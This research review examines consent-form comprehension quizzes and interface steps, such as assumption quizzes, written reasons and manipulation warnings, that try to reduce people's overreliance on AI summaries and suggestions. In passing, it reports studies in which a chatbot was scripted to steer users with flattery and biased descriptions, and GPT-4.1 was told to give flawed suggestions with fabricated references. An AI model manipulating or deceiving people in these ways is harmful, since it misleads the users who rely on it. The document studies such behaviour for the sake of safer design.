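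A trial with a tablet lets us separate questions that patients had practised from new ones. Rowbotham, Astin and colleagues (2013), in *Interactive Informed Consent*, gave patients in San Francisco the consent form for a study of nerve damage caused by chemotherapy. The patients didn't have cancer and weren't joining the study. Some read the form on paper. Others watched a video, read the same form on a tablet and took a seven-question quiz. After a wrong answer, the tablet returned them to the relevant part of the form before they tried again.

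The next day, 55 patients took a 12-question test. The tablet group scored 75% and the paper group 58%. Five of the questions had already appeared in the tablet quiz.

| Questions in the next day's test | Tablet | Paper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five repeated from the quiz | 85.4% | 63.4% | 22.0 points |
| Seven counted as new | 67.6% | 54.1% | 13.5 points |
| The same seven, without the question on injury costs | 62.8% | 53.3% | 9.5 points |

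The last row leaves out a question about what happens if someone needs treatment for an injury caused by the study. Rowbotham and colleagues counted it as new, but the tablet quiz had included a question on nearly the same point. Without it, the tablet group's advantage on new questions is less than half its advantage on repeated ones. So the tablet group seems to have learned something beyond the quiz answers, though less than the headline result suggests.

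Even that gain may not be due to the quiz, which took about four minutes. The tablet group also watched a video of about seven minutes, and participants spent 22.7 minutes on the tablet version compared with 13.2 on paper. Quizzing people on a fact didn't always help them remember it, either. The quiz covered the main reason for the study, but the next day 69% of the tablet group knew it, compared with 72% of the paper group.

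More recently, *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a meta-analysis in which interactive methods seemed to work best, especially with feedback or "teach-back", where patients explain what they have learned in their own words. Patients can't pass teach-back by ruling out silly options, as they can with multiple choice. But if the listener checks the explanation against a faulty summary, patients can repeat its errors and still pass.

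### Online forms with questions built in

People who take part in online studies usually skip the consent form. Across seven studies with 7,378 people, *Participants Do Not Read Consent Forms in Online Studies* estimates that only 6% to 8.9% could plausibly have read it. Questions inside the form can slow people down. In *Informed Consent for Online Research*, Geier, Adams and colleagues (2021) randomly gave 576 people one of six versions of a form. Those given the most interactive version, which had brief questions built in, understood it best.

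*Enhancing comprehension of online informed consent* repeated the test with 749 American adults, because the earlier participants had been students. Two of the six versions presented the form page by page with embedded questions, and people who saw them scored significantly higher on a seven-question test than people who saw any of the other four. Making the form shorter, simpler or better formatted had no clear effect, even though participants most often asked for a shorter form.

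The reported statistics imply that the version people saw accounted for about 39% of the variation in their scores, which is very large for a change in format. One test question was who led the study, which people could easily pick up from an embedded question. If the embedded questions covered the same details as the final test, much of this result could be due to practice, as in the tablet trial. The researchers had also told participants that the study was about consent forms, so people may have read more carefully than usual. Even so, only 39.1% claimed to have read the whole form.

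### When quizzes become routine

These participants took a quiz once or twice, but customers accept new terms many times a year. Even if quizzes make them stop and think at first, they might eventually click through without thinking. *The Dilemma of User Engagement in Privacy Notices* (Karegar, Pettersson and Fischer-Hübner, 2020) reports this pattern for a different kind of consent form. In a laboratory experiment with 80 people, dragging and dropping items of personal data drew more attention to those items than the other ways of consenting did, but the difference disappeared after people had seen the forms repeatedly.

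A quiz requires an answer, so it might hold attention for longer than dragging and dropping does. None of the quiz trials described here tested this. The online study with 749 adults recruited people who were used to surveys and mentions that habituation may have affected the results, but it didn't measure habituation. Among those who had skipped or skimmed the form, 17.6% said they did so because all consent forms looked the same. If every company used the same six questions about privacy, people might come to see quizzes the same way and learn the usual answers without looking at the terms.

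People can also learn how to get past a quiz. The tablet in the medical trial moved on after three attempts at a question, even if the last answer was wrong. With four options, someone who clicked at random without repeating an answer would have a 75% chance of getting each question right within three attempts. Ma and colleagues made this harder by allowing only two attempts and not revealing the right answers between them. But a customer who uses a chatbot to summarise the contract can also ask it to take the quiz. This could help the customer. If the chatbot has misread the notice period as 30 days and the answer key comes from the contract, its wrong answer would expose the error.

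### AI-written summaries and AI-written quizzes

No published trial seems to have given people an AI summary with known errors, quizzed them, and counted how many errors they caught. The closest work is *The use of large language models to enhance cancer clinical trial educational materials* (Gao, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4 summarised consent forms for cancer trials and wrote 1,335 multiple-choice questions. It based the questions on the forms rather than the summaries, so in principle they could expose mistakes in the summaries.

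In the study, crowd workers answered the questions to test the answer key, while patients read a summary and took a survey instead. More than 80% of the survey responses reported better understanding of the trial, but that again measures how informed people felt. Cancer doctors had also edited the summaries that patients saw, so the survey couldn't show how patients would react to GPT-4's own errors. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, a 2026 review, reports that the model's errors were unsupported additions, made when it elaborated beyond the source text. Waters (2025), in *AI meets informed consent*, reports that summaries had slightly fewer inaccuracies and gaps when GPT-4 first extracted the relevant sections and then simplified them in stages.

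The questions also had errors. The crowd workers' answers matched GPT-4's more than 85% of the time. The researchers examined 78 of the disputed questions and found 17 faulty, including 7 with wrong answer keys. Wrong keys should be much rarer among all 1,335 questions, because people are more likely to dispute a question when its key is wrong. *Dynamik* (2025) used AI-written quizzes to test listening comprehension, and people had to correct them by hand for problems including calculation errors, logical inconsistencies and unbalanced answer choices. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but someone would still need to check their quizzes against the source document before using them to refuse consent.

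A wrong answer key does the most harm to people who have read carefully. Suppose the same model wrote the summary and the key for the service contract quiz, and both give 30 days where the contract says 60. A customer who has read the contract answers 60, loses a mark and may start to doubt what they read. The quiz has six questions and a pass mark of five, so if the key has a second error, a customer who understands the whole contract will fail. One who believes everything in the summary may still get full marks.

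## Questions and written reasons before accepting AI output

A customer can often answer a comprehension quiz about the contract's terms by repeating the summary. A question about the summary itself, such as "Why do you accept this figure?", asks the customer to examine the claim before relying on it, and it needs no answer key.

Asking people to write a reason before they accept AI output can help them reject its errors. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec found that when students had to write a reason for accepting or rejecting each AI suggestion, they accepted 41% of the flawed ones instead of 65%, and no fewer of the sound ones. But the students were judging suggestions about their own work, which they knew far better than most customers know a contract. Other versions of the idea have had little or no effect.

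### Cognitive forcing functions

A cognitive forcing function is an interface step that makes people think about an AI output before they can accept it. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) give as examples checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that doctors must consider another diagnosis before accepting the first.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in three ways: people had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's recommendation, or choose whether and when to see it. These steps reduced overreliance more than explanations did, according to Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance the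 most.

None of the three suits an unread contract very well. A customer who hasn't read the contract can't decide what the notice period is before seeing the summary, and waiting ten seconds for the summary won't help them work it out. Questions about the summary at least give them something specific to think about.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites evidence that forcing helps more for people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they are inclined to think hard even when they don't have to. Those people may be the most likely to open the contract even without forcing.

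### The assumptions quiz and the what-if questions

Ghosh and colleagues compared two kinds of question in July and August 2025. They recruited 214 online participants from Britain and the United States. Each participant reviewed five pieces of AI-assisted writing, including a news summary, an analysis of product reviews and a reorganised set of council minutes. GPT-4o had produced a plan for each piece and a draft that followed the plan. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one had irrelevant steps.

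Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were for use. What came next depended on their group:

- 45 people took an assumptions quiz. They picked a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it, either from a list or in their own words.
- 50 people answered what-if questions. They chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- 59 people did both.
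- 60 people just clicked "Proceed".

Neither set of questions had right or wrong answers. Participants then rated the output again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers used this feedback to judge whether participants had noticed the error.

Overreliance was lowest after the assumptions quiz and highest after the what-if questions. The difference was statistically significant, and the reported test implies it was at most about 20 percentage points. Underreliance was also lowest in the assumptions group, though not significantly, so the quiz doesn't seem to have simply made people warier.

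The comparison with asking no questions matters more to a designer, but none of the three sets of questions led to significantly less overreliance than clicking "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions quiz reduced overreliance most effectively, but its advantage over the what-if questions could be partly because the what-if questions increased overreliance.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It reverses the order of the unadjusted results, with accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for both sets of questions, 52% for no questions and 58% for the what-if questions. The most likely explanation is that the second analysis counted mistakes instead of correct judgements. That would also explain why it gives higher "accuracy" for the tasks with planted errors, where unadjusted accuracy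 was lower.

If that explanation is right, people made mistakes 33% of the time after the assumptions quiz and 52% of the time without questions, which would be a substantial benefit. But the paper reports conflicting significance tests for this difference, with p-values of 0.002 and 0.33. The quiz looks promising, but its benefit remains unproven until someone resolves this conflict.

Ghosh and colleagues treated a changed readiness rating as a sign that someone had reconsidered their trust. People changed their ratings more often after the assumptions quiz than after clicking "Proceed", but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for individual differences. A change in either direction counted, so the measure can't show whether trust became better calibrated. The four groups also didn't differ significantly in how much critical thinking they felt they had done.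 People who answered both sets of questions found them more helpful than people who answered only one set did, but answering both didn't significantly reduce overreliance.

Interviews with another 12 people suggest that the questions might help partly by sending people back to the source text. Seven of the 12 looked at the source only after seeing the AI's plan and draft. When participants had to answer questions about the plan, they often went back to the source, including parts they had overlooked. One realised that the plan relied on information the source didn't contain.

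### Written reasons for each decision

Tao and colleagues ran their experiment in a data science course at an American university. Students spent 20 minutes writing a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had told the model to make four suggestions flawed. One cited a fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and one proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

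All the students saw a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes. In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Decision only | Decision with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Discrimination | 16 points | 45 points |
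| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students accepted flawed suggestions less often, for all four kinds of flaw. They accepted sound suggestions slightly more often, but that rise could easily be due to chance. Discrimination between sound and flawed suggestions nearly tripled, so the effect was much more than general wariness. The drop in the number of students who accepted every suggestion was less certain (p = 0.068).

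Making students decide on each suggestion separately didn't seem to help by itself. In a third group, which had a button for accepting everything at once, 32% used it, almost the same as the 31% who accepted all eight suggestions one by one. Students became more selective only when they also had to give a reason.

The experiment can't show whether writing reasons helped students or whether they just needed the extra time. Students who didn't accept everything typically took about five minutes over the eight decisions when they had to write reasons, compared with two minutes when they didn't. Being asked for reasons may also have made students suspect that something was wrong, although suspicion alone would probably have lowered acceptance of the sound suggestions too. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally see, so the acceptance rates don't show how often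 students accept suggestions in ordinary use.

Many of the reasons were superficial. Students often justified accepting flawed suggestions with remarks such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable", and some repeated the benefits claimed in the suggestion itself. Others applied a general rule, such as "extra evidence is always good", without asking whether this evidence was real. Some students who rejected flawed suggestions put in no more effort, writing "Not really necessary" for every one.

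Students also gave poor reasons for rejecting the fabricated theory. Of those who turned it down, 24 objected that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Only 14 mentioned that it might be false. A student who rejects a theory because it contradicts their argument will also reject true ones, so the improvement in discrimination may overstate how much the students improved at evaluating suggestions.

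Tao and colleagues worry that written reasons will mostly help people who already know the subject. Some of the students who recognised the fabrication knew enough about theories of learning to see that it didn't fit. The researchers didn't measure students' knowledge beforehand, so they couldn't test this. If they're right, the same question about a contract would help a lawyer more than someone signing their first lease.

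### When forcing didn't help

Ashktorab and colleagues found no reliable benefit in a task much closer to checking a summary. Their 34 participants worked at the researchers' company, and each edited eight AI answers to questions about its policies on subjects such as leave and travel. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants could see the relevant policy document, which averaged about 555 words, and had instructions to check the answers against it. The model was Flan-T5-XXL, which is very weak by current standards.

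Each participant used one of three forcing functions on half of the tasks. Some had to write their own answer before seeing the AI's, and some had to read the document before seeing the whole task. For the rest, the interface highlighted sentences in the document that resembled the AI's answer, which is closer to a cited passage than to a forced pause.

The final responses scored about 5.8 out of 6 for quality when the AI's answer was right and 4.3 when it was wrong. None of the forcing functions significantly reduced this loss. With only 34 people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. There was also little overreliance to reduce, because participants used 92% of the right answers and only 13% of the wrong ones. The short document and the instruction to check it had apparently already prevented most overreliance.

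Making people answer first doesn't fully protect them from AI errors, as some of the participants' mistakes show. One participant correctly wrote that they didn't have the information to answer a question about benefits, then saw the AI's false answer and rewrote their response to match it. Others combined their own answer with the AI's. One kept the AI's claim that an employee could use the corporate credit card for a personal hotel stay, but added that the employee had to use a personal card. A yes-or-no measure of acceptance would miss these mixed responses.

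Forcing also failed in a larger study of psychiatric decisions. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* had noted that nobody had explored how forcing might affect such decisions, and Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) then did so in *Scientific Reports*. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports that three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in 373 participants' judgements of violence risk. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition, which fits the earlier evidence that forcing helps them least.

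Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a compulsory written reply. They asked 150 Americans to use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to steer some decisions through flattery, biased descriptions and similar tactics. In two of the five groups, an animated dog barked and asked a question about the conversation when a program detected manipulation. One group could dismiss the question, and the other had to write a reply before continuing.

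| Group | Steered recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning significantly reduced how often people chose a hotel that was more expensive and lower rated than the alternative. Half of the people without warnings chose such a hotel, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the warning. The two warning groups didn't differ significantly, so the result doesn't show that writing a reply did harm, but it gives no reason to think the extra effort helped.

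The two groups were writing different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the one for students. The students had to defend a decision about a specific suggestion, while the chatbot users had to answer a question that interrupted their conversation and could enter any text to continue. The detector also raised several false alarms per person on average, which may have made the replies feel pointless. The figures in the table cover only steered recommendations, so the successful warning could have worked partly by making people warier of all the chatbot's advice.

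### How people respond to being slowed down

People will avoid a forcing step they can't tolerate, even if it is effective. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people wrote short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot and with six deliberately inconvenient ones. One required prompts of at least 20 words and gave replies half as long. Another asked users for a tentative answer before giving its own. Two made the reply hard to keep on the screen, one limited it to a sentence, and one replied only with questions.

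All six versions increased the workload and the time taken. Participants took an average of 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot, and the long-prompt version added 3.41 minutes. One participant considered it a poor trade to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". Another got past the minimum length by typing strings of single letters, and a third pasted the chatbot's earlier replies into new prompts. People could fill a compulsory box for written reasons with nonsense just as easily.

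People felt more ownership of their writing with all six versions, and with five of the six they also remembered more of what they had written. The chatbot that only asked questions roughly doubled recall, from 0.38 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. Better recall is useful for a student, but it doesn't protect a customer who remembers the wrong notice period. Chen and Gero didn't test whether people accepted fewer wrong answers.

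The chatbot's questions could help some people and hinder others. Some participants liked them because they were still working out what they thought. One participant, who had already chosen an argument and wanted information to support it, found them frustrating. A customer who wants to know the notice period is in a similar position, because being asked what they think it should be won't tell them what it is.

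All six versions also took longer on average than writing the paragraph without AI. If answering questions about a summary takes longer than reading a short contract, the customer would do better to read the contract.

### Reflection without the document

People can reflect usefully on an AI output only if they have something to compare it with, such as the source text or their own knowledge of the subject. In most of the experiments that measured how people judged AI output, participants had something to compare it with.

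| Experiment | What people judged | What they could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Plans and drafts | Source texts of up to 971 words |
| Tao and colleagues | Suggestions for their own proposals | Their own drafts and what they knew from the course |
| Ashktorab and colleagues | Answers about company policy | The policy document |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | A chatbot's advice | Online listings for the hotels, and general knowledge |

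None of these studies gave people a summary of a document without the document itself. Suppose a customer has read only a contract summary that wrongly gives the notice period as 30 days, and has to explain why they accept that figure. A customer with no reason to doubt it might write "a month is normal", which sounds sensible and may make them more confident in the wrong number. Asked the same question, someone who has signed several such contracts might remember that 60 days is common and open this one to check.

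Reflection should work better for errors that readers can detect from the summary alone. In an earlier example, a summary gave the right end date and notice period but the wrong last day to cancel. A customer who had to explain that deadline could find the mistake by counting back from the end date. The students' answers fit this distinction. Those who rejected the illogical conclusion mostly identified what was wrong with it, which they could do by reasoning. Far fewer recognised that the theory was fabricated, because that took outside knowledge or a search.

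Questions might also help with omissions, which most other aids don't reveal. For example, a customer might have to answer, "What would you expect this contract to cover that the summary doesn't mention?" Someone who knows that service contracts often cover disputes might then look for the arbitration clause. One of the planted errors in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment was a missing step, but they didn't test whether the questions helped more with that error than with the others. Their participants also had the full text to compare with the plan, whereas a customer with only a summary would have to know what such contracts usually contain.

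Writing reasons is cheap enough to be worth trying. It took the more selective students about 22 extra seconds per suggestion. For a summary with ten claims, that comes to nearly four minutes, or about $2.45 at $40 an hour. If one summary in ten misstates the notice period and each such error costs $600, written reasons would pay for themselves by exposing about 4% of the errors in time, ignoring the small cost of looking up the clause. The students did far better than that, but they knew their own proposals. A customer who knows nothing about notice periods and never opens the contract might catch none of the errors.

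It might therefore be better to ask a question that the customer can't answer from the summary. Tao and colleagues propose adding prompts about what evidence people should look for before they accept a suggestion. For the service contract, a designer could require the customer to select the clause that supports the 30-day figure. The customer would then have to open the contract, where they would find 60 days. Asking this about every claim would be tedious, so the designer might reserve it for the few terms where an error would do the most harm.
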